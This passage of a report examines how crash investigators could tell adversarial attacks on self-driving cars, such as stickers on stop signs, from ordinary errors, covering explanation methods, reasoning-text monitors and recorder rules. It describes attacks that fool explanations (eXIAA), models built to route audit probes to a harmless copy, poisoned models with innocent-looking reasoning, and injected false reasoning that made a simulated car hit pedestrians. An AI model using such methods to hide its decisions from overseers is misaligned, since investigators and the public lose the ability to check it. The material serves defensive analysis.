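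Some faults also disappear by themselves. Nascimento and colleagues mention electromagnetic interference that flips a single bit of sensor data, and a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. A car that suffered either fault might pass every test the next morning, and so might a car that somebody had attacked with a projector for half a second. Tools that search for a cause by re-running the crash in a simulator can't help much if nobody can recreate the conditions.

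The manufacturer may have replaced the model with an update by the time anyone investigates a failure. Investigators can learn little about the old version by testing the new one. The researchers who used phantom images repeated their experiments on a newer version of Autopilot and found that the trick still worked. If it had failed, they would have learned only that the newer version resisted it.

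Updates may also become easier to release. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents on vehicles, describes a Dutch proposal of October 2026 to a UN group on AI in vehicles. The proposal would regulate AI through the manufacturer's management processes, so model updates would not each need a new approval. That would probably speed up safety fixes, but authorities would have fewer chances to examine any given version, and whether old versions are kept would depend more on the manufacturer.

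### Do attacks have fingerprints?

There is some evidence that attacks look different from normal driving. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested five kinds of attack on two types of small research vehicle and measured changes in steering, processing time and the rate at which the vehicle handled camera frames. They report that the attacks left consistent and separable "fingerprints". For instance, flooding or delaying the system lowered the frame rate but had little effect on steering.

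But these comparisons were with normal driving, whereas an investigator needs to compare an attack with an ordinary error. When the team projected false lane lines onto the track, the vehicle steered off course, but processing time hardly changed. A misleading shadow or an old road marking could well have the same effect, since in each case the model responds to what the camera records.

Increased processing time, one of the clearer signs of an attack, also depends on how the team ran the experiment. An attack that altered each image in several steps slowed processing because the vehicle itself did the calculations. A sticker designed at home would add no such load. The vehicles travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second with one camera and controlled lighting, so the results may not carry over to a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor.

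### How much one image can change

A calculation shows what kind of evidence would help. Its numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real rates. Suppose that cars misread one stop sign in every 10 million encounters through ordinary error, that one encounter in a billion involves a sign somebody has tampered with, and that the tampering succeeds half the time.

In 10 billion encounters there would be 1,000 natural misreadings and 10 tampered signs, 5 of which the cars would misread. If all an investigator knows is that a car misread a stop sign, the odds of attack against error are therefore 5 to 1,000, or 1 to 200. Bayes' rule gives the effect of further evidence:

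odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there was an attack ÷ probability of the evidence if there was an error)

Say the car stored only its list of objects, which shows a speed-limit sign where the stop sign should be. If this list is equally likely after an attack and after an error, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 200. More entries of the same kind wouldn't change the odds.

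If the car also stored the camera image, it might show a pattern of stickers known from published attacks. Suppose this pattern appears in 80% of successful attacks and 0.04% of natural misreadings, making it 2,000 times as likely under tampering. Seeing it would raise the odds of an attack from 1:200 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. Among the original encounters, 4 of the 5 attacks would show the pattern, compared with an average of only 0.4 of the 1,000 natural errors.

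The result depends heavily on the details of the image. If it shows only ordinary stickers, of a kind present in 1% of natural misreadings, 4 attacks and 10 natural errors fit the image, so the probability of an attack is only 29%. The police officer in the first section found "several stickers", which could describe either case.

The starting odds of an attack matter just as much. A success rate of half is generous, given how often published attacks failed on production cars. If tampering worked only once in a hundred attempts, the odds would start at 1 to 10,000, and even the image with the known pattern would only raise them to 1 to 5. If the success rate were half but somebody had been altering signs in the town that week, so that one encounter there in 100,000 involved a tampered sign, the odds would start at 50 to 1 in favour of an attack. Asking the local road authority about tampered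 signs might therefore be more useful than spending another month examining the car's software.

### Three standards and one sticker

Engineers usually divide the causes of danger among three international standards. This helps them assign work during design, but an adversarial input doesn't fit neatly under any of them.

| Standard | Type of cause | Ordinary example | The stickers on the stop sign |
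|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunction of electrical or electronic systems | A camera loses power | Poor fit: the camera, processor and code all worked |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance of a system that works as designed | A model misses a sign in fog | Partial fit: the model failed on a sign that people can read, but somebody arranged the failure |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attack on a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems | An intruder alters messages on the internal network | Partial fit: somebody acted deliberately, but nobody broke into the car |

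The stickers work only because the model performs poorly on them, so a crash they cause can be classed as both an "attack" and "insufficient performance". At a company with a separate team for each standard, the safety engineers could treat stickers as a security problem while the security engineers focused on the car's networks. After a crash, both teams could truthfully report that they had followed their standard.

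Methods of investigation are similarly divided between attacks and ordinary failures. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which studied groups of cooperating language models, not vehicles, found that methods for tracing poisoned data did poorly at locating the step where an ordinary failure began. If that also holds for vehicles, an investigator who assumes an attack and chooses tools to match may have trouble discovering that the cause was an ordinary error.

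### End-to-end systems

Many of these difficulties get worse in end-to-end systems, where a single learned model does all the driving. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on such systems to the UN working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper lists limited visibility into decisions, problems with reproducibility and difficulty with root-cause analysis after accidents as concerns. It also lists advantages, including flexible responses to traffic and lower costs because the systems rely less on detailed maps. However, relying less on maps also weakens a useful check on stop-sign recognition.

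Japan suggests that the group first identify the main issues, then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amending the rules. It doesn't propose any specific requirement yet.

Modular and end-to-end systems can both be partly transparent. Modular systems still contain opaque models. LAV, which braked for the red truck, is modular, and an investigator could learn from its records that the braking estimate was 0.2 but not why. An end-to-end model can store readable intermediate outputs for an investigator, such as the list of objects mentioned in the first section.

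A developer can test whether the path depends on such a list by changing the list and checking whether the path changes. She can also build the model so that it calculates the path only from the readable output, though it then starts to resemble a modular system. I therefore expect the two designs to differ in degree.

The hand-overs between modules in a modular system still help to show where an error first appeared, but that often won't separate an attack from an ordinary error, because a sticker and glare can both cause errors that first appear in perception. In the Bayesian example, the camera image changed the odds, and either kind of system can store camera images.

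### Who gains from an attack?

The people best placed to say whether there was an attack often have an interest in the answer. By blaming an attacker, a manufacturer can shift responsibility for a crash and defend its model's general performance. But it also admits that its cars can be attacked, and such a vulnerability may lead to a recall, as it did after the Jeep demonstration. The manufacturer might therefore prefer to call the crash a rare perception error and promise an update.

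People involved in a crash also have reasons to favor one explanation over the other. The injured van driver gains little from blaming an attacker whom the police can't find, so he would probably rather blame the model or argue that the company should have protected it. A person who was supposed to be supervising a level 2 car has a reason to claim that someone hacked it, because that would shift blame away from them.

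Some disputes end when the manufacturer admits that its system made an error. The Autopian reports that a Li Auto L9 braked sharply on a Chinese expressway as it passed under a billboard advertising vans, and that another vehicle reportedly hit it from behind. The owner blamed the automatic braking system and demanded 20,000 yuan, about $2,750. Li Auto eventually confirmed that the system had mistaken the advertisement for a real vehicle. The admission is fairly strong evidence because it went against the company's interest, although the sum was small and a video already showed the car slowing.

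Without a video, the manufacturer may hold the only image of the sign. The company has a reason to release an image that shows suspicious stickers and to withhold one that shows a clean sign. An investigator who is told that no image exists should find out whether the car normally stores one and who had access to it after the crash.

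## Can explanation methods show that a decision was manipulated?

If the robotaxi's manufacturer provides the camera image and the version of the model that processed it, the investigator can apply explanation methods. Researchers developed these methods largely to debug learned models and decide how far to trust them, but Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that they could also help regulators and insurers judge diligence and liability after an accident. An explanation can sometimes show that the stickers changed the model's output, but not that somebody put them there for that purpose. Some explanations also describe the model inaccurately.

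The main methods used in driving answer different questions.

| Method | What it can answer about the stop-sign crash | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the image raised the speed-limit score? | How those parts came to be there |
| Surrogate model | Which simple rule does the model roughly follow? | Whether the rule holds for this image |
| Counterfactual | Would the car have stopped if the sign had been clean? | Whether other changes would also have made it stop |
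| Interpretable intermediate output | What did perception report to the planner? | Why perception reported it |
| Explanation in words | What reason does the system give? | Whether that reason affected the decision |

### Where the score came from

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a camera image, the result is usually a heat map. The simplest kind, a saliency map, uses the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. This can miss important pixels. If the model's confidence that it is seeing a stop sign is already near its maximum, a slight change to one letter barely affects that confidence, so the whole word "STOP" may receive scores near zero.

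Integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, give the formula. For a model *F*, an input *x* and a baseline *x*⁰, part *i* of the input receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + β(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dβ

where β runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

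For a model with two inputs, F = x₁·x₂, the inputs along the path from the baseline (0, 0) to the point (2, 3) are 2β and 3β. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, or 3β, which averages 1.5 over the path. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, 2, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, or 2β, which averages 1, and multiplying this by the change in x₂, 3, also gives 3. The two attributions sum to the model's output, 6.

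Suppose x₁ measures a sticker and x₂ measures the sign's own paint. The method would give each 3 whether a vandal, a road worker or the wind had put the sticker there, because it divides a score among the parts of an image, and the image doesn't show how the sticker got there.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (2, 0), x₁ never changes along the path, so it receives 0 and x₂ receives all 6. An investigator can therefore use a photograph of the same sign without the stickers as the baseline. If the two photographs line up exactly and the light is the same, only the pixels covered by the stickers can receive a nonzero score, and their scores add up to the change the stickers caused in the model's output. That would be good evidence about the stickers' effect, but a splash of mud in the same place could produce the same scores.

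Developers also use feature attribution to study a model's general behavior. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a study that applied SHAP, which uses game theory to divide credit among inputs, to a model that follows the car in front. The distance between the cars and their forward speeds had the most influence on whether the model sped up, slowed down or did neither, so a developer could consider removing the other two inputs. But these results were averages over many decisions, whereas a crash investigator has to explain a single decision.

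### Simpler models and altered scenes

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate an opaque one. LIME, a common method, builds a surrogate for a single decision. It alters the input many times, records the model's output each time and fits a weighted sum to the results. For the robotaxi, LIME might give a large positive weight to the sign's red edge and a large negative weight to a patch in the lower corner.

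A surrogate for a whole driving model would be more ambitious, and Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel list no example of one for end-to-end driving. Even a good surrogate could fail on manipulated inputs. If a decision tree agrees with the model on 99 of every 100 signs, the two are still quite likely to disagree on a sign that an attacker has altered, because the attacker was looking for signs that make the model behave strangely.

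Counterfactual explanations come closest to what the investigator needs. To produce one, she changes something in the scene and runs the model again. In an example that Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel reproduce, removing a pedestrian from an image changed a driving model's decision from "Stop" to "Go". For the robotaxi, she would use the stored image to make the first section's comparison with and without stickers.

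The edit must remove the object without leaving traces or adding flaws. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools that remove objects from camera images, for use in an experiment on driving models. Five people rated the results, and the best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5. The researchers still discarded scenes that contained traces of the removed object, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights. In a crash investigation, a leftover trace of the stickers could make them appear harmless, and a flaw in the edited area could itself affect the car's decision.

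It may also be unclear what to remove. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the objects in road scenes by whether removing them would change the car's behaviour. A green light might cause the car to drive on, for example, while a parked van might be irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6, a large general-purpose AI model, produced the first version, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 scenes. Most corrections changed whether an object counted as a cause.

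Several changes can each reverse the same decision. Suppose the model recognises the sign if the investigator removes the stickers, and also if she leaves them on and removes the low sun. The crash then needed both the stickers and the low sun. Whether the attacker or the weather is "the" cause is a legal question that more runs of the model won't settle.

### Readable outputs and commentary

Readable intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, can be useful while there's still time to act. For the 35 mph sign altered with tape, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel imagine a dashboard message that the limit is 85 mph and the car is accelerating. A passenger who had read the real sign could then press the emergency stop. In a log, the message would show that the car misread the sign before it accelerated, but a dirty sign could have produced the same entry.

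Explanations in words are easier to follow, but they may come from a model that has no part in the driving. The same study tested Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, on six short driving videos. It did well on three scenes with ordinary questions and badly on three with harder or misleading questions. When asked why a car was turning left, although the car was turning right, the model replied that it was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic. In another scene, the model reported a red light where there was no traffic light. When a car drove through a red light, the model said the light had turned green.

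Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel sort such cases into four combinations:

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct action** | The goal: the car brakes for a pedestrian, and the explanation names the pedestrian | The car turns right properly, and the explanation gives a reason for turning left |
| **Incorrect action** | The car runs a red light, and the explanation identifies the mistake | The car runs a red light, and the explanation describes a green one |

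They call an incorrect action with an incorrect explanation the "most undesirable" combination. It is also the one that misleads an inquiry, because an investigator who believes the light was green may examine the traffic light first.

However, an explanation can be wrong about the road or wrong about the computation, and the four combinations don't distinguish these errors. If the car's perception had mistakenly registered a green light, a log entry of "green" would be false about the road but true about the computation, and it would be valuable evidence that the error arose in perception. Video-LLaVA had access only to a video, not to the car's software, so its report of a green light was no evidence about that software. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation behind a decision, and plausible if people find it convincing.

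### Can an odd explanation raise the alarm?

An unusual heat map might reveal an attack if the score for a genuine stop sign normally comes from the lettering and the edge, while the score for an altered sign comes from a small patch. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) is part of a line of research that uses explanations this way.

A high detection rate wouldn't be enough to make such a detector useful on the road. The previous section's invented figures were 10 tampered signs in 10 billion encounters. At that rate, a detector that caught 95% of tampered signs and raised a false alarm for 1% of the others would find 9 or 10 of the tampered signs and raise about 100 million false alarms.

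After a crash, an alarm is more likely to be right because the investigator only has to consider signs that a car misread. Of these, 5 had been tampered with and 1,000 had not. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 5 of the tampered signs and 10 of the others, so about a third of its alarms would be right. But the false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 1% here, because a model that misreads a sign due to a shadow also bases its score on an unusual part of the image, and the heat map may look just as unusual as it does after tampering. If the detector flagged 30% of the natural misreadings, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on natural errors as well as on signs that the model reads correctly.

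They also need to test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker can look for a pattern that makes the model misread the sign while the heat map stays normal. Finding one is harder when the explanation is closely tied to the model's answer, but the connection can be loose.

### Changing the explanation and keeping the answer

Pesce and colleagues developed an attack, eXIAA, that alters an image so that the explanation changes a lot but the model's answer hardly changes. The attacker needs only the model's outputs and explanations. The method faintly blends into the original image features from an image of the class that the model considers second most likely.

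In one test, the blended features made up 3% of the affected values. A brightness of 200 mixed with one of 100 at that strength becomes 197, which nobody would notice. The test used an image classifier called ViT-B16, the explanation method DeepLIFT SHAP and the most important 20% of the positive features. The explanation changed by 88.6%, while the model's confidence in its answer changed by only 1.44% on average. (The first figure is the sum of all changes in the heat map as a share of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%.)

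Random noise at the same settings changed the explanation by 41.1%, which may be the more important result for an investigator. If faint noise can change a heat map this much, an unexpected heat map is weak evidence of an attack, because dust on the lens or image compression might have a similar effect.

The attack's results also depended on the model. On ResNet-18, an older design, the same settings gave 49.0% for the attack and 41.9% for noise. When the attack used only the most important 1% of features, noise did slightly better, at 15.1% compared with 11.5% for the attack.

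These experiments digitally altered images from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and included no driving tests. They show that an attack can change the explanation without changing the answer. Someone using stickers would want the reverse, to change the answer and keep the explanation normal. The experiments do not show that anyone can defeat a detector in traffic.

Pesce and colleagues tested no defence, though they suggest training models on such altered images to see whether that makes them more robust. *SHLIME* (2025) mentions work by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who found a similar weakness and proposed ways to make explanations of image models more stable. As a simple precaution, an investigator can add faint noise to many copies of the stored image and run the explanation method on each. She can put more trust in a patch that stands out in nearly all the resulting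 maps than in one that appears in a single map. She should also work from the original sensor data, since anyone able to edit the stored image could alter it to produce the explanation they wanted.

### Models built to look innocent

A system may be designed to mislead explanation methods. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model with altered inputs, such as an image with several squares greyed out. These images look different from anything a camera records on the road. A dishonest developer, or an intruder who has replaced the car's software, could add a component that recognises them and sends them to a harmless second model, while real camera images still go to the harmful one. The explanation would then accurately describe the harmless model, which does not control the car.

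*SHLIME* attempts to defend SHAP and LIME against attacks that fool them. It also cites Lipton's 2017 warning that people can shape after-the-fact explanations to hide malicious intentions.

An investigator can make some checks without a new explanation method. One is whether the surrogate reproduces the model's actual output on the stored image. In the example from the first section, the model scored the altered sign 0.31 for a stop sign, so a surrogate that predicts 0.90 for the same image does not describe the model's decision. The investigator can also test the model with ordinary photographs, such as one of the sign after cleaning, which a hidden component would be less able to identify as tests. Comparing the car's software with the approved version, as after a tampered update, might expose an intruder's replacement, but it won't help if the approved version was itself designed to deceive.

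Models that reason in words can mislead in a similar way. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites research by Severi and colleagues in which poisoned language models responded to a hidden trigger while their written reasoning looked harmless. Severi and colleagues suggest comparing the reasoning with the final response, since the poisoning may leave a mismatch between them.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

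An explanation can also fail without any attacker. One basic check is to replace the model's parameters with random numbers and compute the heat map again. This erases what the model learned about stop signs, so a map that depended on that learning should change completely. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that in earlier studies many saliency maps stayed the same after this change. Such a map may only trace edges in the photograph, in which case it would highlight the outline of a sticker whether or not the model had responded to the sticker.

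The paper mentions a related problem with Grad-CAM, another heat-map method, which sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving model hadn't used. It also warns that explanations can lag behind updates to the driving model, so an investigator could receive a heat map that describes an earlier version of the model.

The random-number check takes little effort. Before relying on a heat map, an investigator can run the check on the same model with the same explanation software, and discard any method that fails. Passing the check doesn't prove that a method is right.

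*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* recommends a different solution, in which the driving model produces its action and a reason in words during the same computation. Several experiments from 2026 show that the reason can still fail to match the action, although the paper says this design prevents that.

### Cars that give reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a driving path. The best-known open examples are Nvidia's Alpamayo models. Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters, writes a short text giving a manoeuvre and a reason for it, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red, and then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. An investigator would very much want a log of these texts, but before using it as evidence, she would have to know whether the texts affected the path and whether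 they matched it.

In some designs, the explanatory text can't have affected the planned path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, explains that both may come from the same visual features without the path depending on the text. One practical reason for such designs is that generating long texts is too slow for real-time driving. In the Alpamayo models, the part that calculates the path does receive the text, so researchers have to test how much the text affects the path.

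In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator and replaced the model's own text with a false statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the car always stopped when the model used its own text, but hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 runs with the false text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, the false text led to a collision in 3 of 4 runs. It made no difference when a stopped car blocked the lane. On an empty road, false text reporting a car ahead slowed the vehicle, which covered 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds.

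ORION, a model from another developer, gave a very different result. Its text influenced its driving, but the meaning of the text did not. A text that had made ORION brake shortened the planned path by 0.437 metres on average, and the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. Yet ORION's text and driving agreed more often than Alpamayo's did in most of the scenes, probably because ORION's text and driving both responded to the same camera images. An investigator who checked only whether the text matched the action would therefore have wrongly trusted ORION over Alpamayo.

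The figures for Alpamayo are probably too high for real roads. Nvidia trained the model on real recordings, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have led it to rely more on the text.

Manalu and colleagues used Nvidia's own road recordings, which suit Alpamayo better. They edited the model's text, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the effect of rewording alone. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the text's meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about five times the effect of changing its meaning.

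In a smaller test, Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 several contradictory reasons for one scene, and the planned path stayed the same every time.

Differences between the scenes may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the text has more influence when an obstacle is hard to make out, and Alpamayo may find everything harder to make out in simulated images. But Chembu and colleagues saw no effect even when they hid parts of the model's input, and a single scene isn't enough to explain why. An investigator shouldn't assume that either result holds for a given crash, but could replace the text for that crash scene and measure how far the path moves.

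Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model whose sentences affect its driving can crash because of a false one. ORION is safer in this respect, but its sentences are useless as explanations.

### When the words and the path disagree

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated versions of real drives. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, and 43 of those included a claim that the camera images didn't support, such as describing a car as ahead when it was in the next lane. They found 61 of 75 texts about staying in lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. The team chose the scenes for variety, so the rates may differ in everyday traffic. One person did most of the labelling, although a second agreed on 9 of 10 pairs that both judged.

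Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 described a manoeuvre that the path didn't include. Of the 26 corresponding paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74.

Manalu and colleagues report much worse agreement for the same model. When Alpamayo 1.5's text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 187 of 202 on another dataset. However, the team judged direction by where the path ended, and Yu and colleagues warn that a bend can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. Alpamayo's true rate of disagreement is therefore probably lower than these numbers suggest, but still high enough that a single sentence in a log is poor evidence of what the car did.

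These mismatches could serve as an alarm. Yu and colleagues built a monitor in which an AI model compares the text with the path. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of mismatches found with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. Four AI models scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when given only the path's coordinates, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when also given the path's position relative to the lanes. False alarms remained common, and some unsafe paths matched their text perfectly.

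The monitor checks for unsafe driving, and a mismatch is only weak evidence of an attack. Suppose every attack caused a mismatch, and 26% of natural misreadings did too. A mismatch would then multiply the odds of an attack by 1 ÷ 0.26, or a little under 4. The previous section's odds of 1 to 200 would rise to about 1 to 52.

Changes in the stated reasons may be more informative. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor data of an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1. The path moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reasons changed as when they didn't. It might therefore be useful for a car to save its raw sensor data when its stated reasons change suddenly, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

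Good driving isn't evidence of good reasons either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions about cause and effect in road scenes and found almost no correlation between the accuracy of the models' answers and the accuracy of their paths (r = −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, though this may be partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that shares its language component, answered 70.6% correctly, so some of the training for driving may have damaged Alpamayo's ability to answer such questions.

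Developers can train a model directly to give faithful reasons, meaning reasons that reflect how it decides. Foutter and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish this kind of reasoning from reasoning that improves the driving. Their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions, and by 18% over training that only reduced path errors, while the model still drove competitively. The 4% gain is welcome, but it wouldn't make the model's stated reasons reliable evidence of how it reached a decision.

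### Do explanations help attackers?

Explanations that help an investigator may also help somebody copy or attack the model. Consider a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The gradient for each input is its weight, so one exact gradient explanation reveals all *n* weights, whereas somebody who saw only the outputs would need about *n* queries. Neural networks are more complicated, but many common types behave like this simple model within a small region around each input, so each explanation reveals how the network behaves in one region. An attacker with a good copy could then test stickers on it without the manufacturer noticing.

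eXIAA shows that explanations can help with an attack too, since the attacker uses them to choose which features to insert. On ViT-B16, this more than doubled the effect of random noise. On ResNet-18 the advantage was small, and with few altered features it disappeared, so keeping the explanations secret would have achieved very little there.

Secrecy is a weak defence for other reasons too. The parameters of ORION and the Alpamayo models are already public, so anyone can compute explanations for them. Even if a company keeps its parameters secret, an attacker can buy or rent one of its cars, show it altered signs and observe what it does. If secrecy is the only protection, one leak or one patient attacker is enough to defeat it for the whole fleet. Secrecy would also stop the van driver's expert from checking the manufacturer's account of the crash.

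A manufacturer can explain its vehicles' decisions while limiting what it reveals about the model. Passengers and the public rarely need more than a coarse heat map or a short sentence, which reveal far less than exact gradients. An investigator who needs the gradients can compute them under a duty of confidentiality, on a copy of the model that the manufacturer can't change during the inquiry.

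## What do vehicles record, and would the record show an attack?

Explanation methods are useful only if somebody kept the camera image and the version of the model that processed it. After a crash, an investigator can check three sources. The event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and data on seat belts and airbags. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automated driving system did. The manufacturer or fleet operator may keep logs, which can be far more detailed.

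| | EDR | DSSAD under the 2026 UN rules | Company logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, steering, acceleration, restraints, status of driver assistance | Changes of control, fallbacks and failures; more detail and images around some events | Whatever the company chooses, possibly raw sensor data |
| Trigger | A sudden change of speed, or a safety device firing | Each listed event; a collision or similar event for the detailed data | The company's choice; recording may be continuous |
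| Duration | 5 seconds before impact, and mostly less than a third of a second after | A moment for each listed event; images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event | The company's choice |
| Sampling | Twice a second before impact, much faster during it | One time stamp per event; repeated measurements around a triggering event | Up to the full rate of the sensors |
| Retention | At least three events, with overwriting unless the EDR locks the data | A defined period | The company's choice, within the law |
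| Who can read it | Depends on national or regional law | Authorised parties, through a standard interface | The company, and anyone it has to give the data to |

### The event data recorder

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the rules for event data recorders (EDRs) in cars and light vans. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments negotiate vehicle rules. An EDR constantly refreshes a temporary memory and saves its contents if the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, if an airbag or similar restraint fires, or if a device outside the cabin, such as a pop-up bonnet, deploys to protect pedestrians.

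If the robotaxi hit a stationary van of its own weight at 50 km/h and the two stuck together, the robotaxi would lose about 25 km/h, easily enough to start a recording. But a 2,300 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at the same speed loses only about 1.6 km/h. Without a pop-up bonnet or similar device to trigger a recording, the car might save nothing. Chen and Hynd (2025) warn in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the UK Department for Transport, that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may not trigger an EDR.

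The EDR saves speed, steering angle and acceleration twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. At 50 km/h, the robotaxi travels almost 7 metres between samples. A sample labelled "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. The EDR can therefore show that the robotaxi braked late or not at all, but not exactly where the braking began.

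The regulation defines some entries by what a human driver does. The brake entry records whether somebody pressed the pedal, and the accelerator entry records how much acceleration the driver requested. In a robotaxi, the brake entry could read "off" while the ADS was braking hard, so an investigator would have to rely on the recorded speed and acceleration instead.

The required data include no images, sound, location, date, time or vehicle identification number. An investigator can tie a recording to a particular crash using a counter that goes up each time somebody switches the car on. If the counter stood at 4,812 during the crash and 4,813 at the download, the recording probably comes from the car's last drive. A 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) would adapt the regulation to vehicles that an ADS can drive, but it keeps location, date, time and identity out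 of scope.

The EDR locks a recording after an airbag fires so that later events can't overwrite it, but it doesn't lock recordings of lighter collisions. If an attack made the robotaxi brake suddenly and the car behind bumped into it, a few more bumps over the following months could overwrite the data.

### From who was driving to what the car did

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already required a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). This recorder mainly shows whether the human or the system was driving. That matters a great deal when someone is in the driver's seat, but in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, an investigator usually knows the answer already.

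In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover automated driving systems (ADS) in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that vehicles under the new rules must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). IEEE 1616.1, from the engineering association IEEE, is a voluntary technical standard for these recorders.

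According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the DSSAD time-stamps events such as switching the ADS on or off, leaving the conditions the ADS was designed for, and falling back to a safer state. It also stores a series of measurements around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. Chen and Hynd's list of time-stamped events adds emergency manoeuvres, takeover requests and severe failures of the ADS, the sensors or the vehicle.

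The additions most useful to an inquiry into an attack came late in the drafting. In February 2026 the expert group on recorders approved definitions for detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). An April correction to the draft required images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the recording specifications changed again before the June vote, so the 7-second figure reflects the April correction and not necessarily the text put to the vote. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 97 metres in 7 seconds, enough to include the robotaxi's approach to the stop sign.

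Few cars have to meet these requirements yet. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect in late January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect on drivers or manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, and can notify the UN if it decides that it can't. The UN forum's vote alone therefore doesn't require a robotaxi in Texas to have a DSSAD.

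### A recorder for monitoring safety

The DSSAD's purpose helps explain its gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022), the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed in September 2022 that the DSSAD's main objective was to monitor how safely an ADS performs and to identify when it was in control. People could also use the data for other purposes, including liability.

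A regulator who finds that a fleet has missed 40 stop signs can demand a fix without knowing why the cars missed each one, but a court ruling on a single crash needs evidence that distinguishes an altered sign from a dirty one. This might include raw sensor data, messages between the car's computers, the perception system's scores for the sign, and the identity of the model. The guidance mentions sensor information only in general terms, and neither it nor Chen and Hynd's list mentions network messages or a model's scores.

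The 2022 decision is only part of the explanation, because recording also costs money. Chen and Hynd's team worked with crash investigators to sort the possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", and tried to keep the burden on manufacturers low. A recorder intended mainly for liability would have had the same costs, although its designers might have ranked evidence of cause higher.

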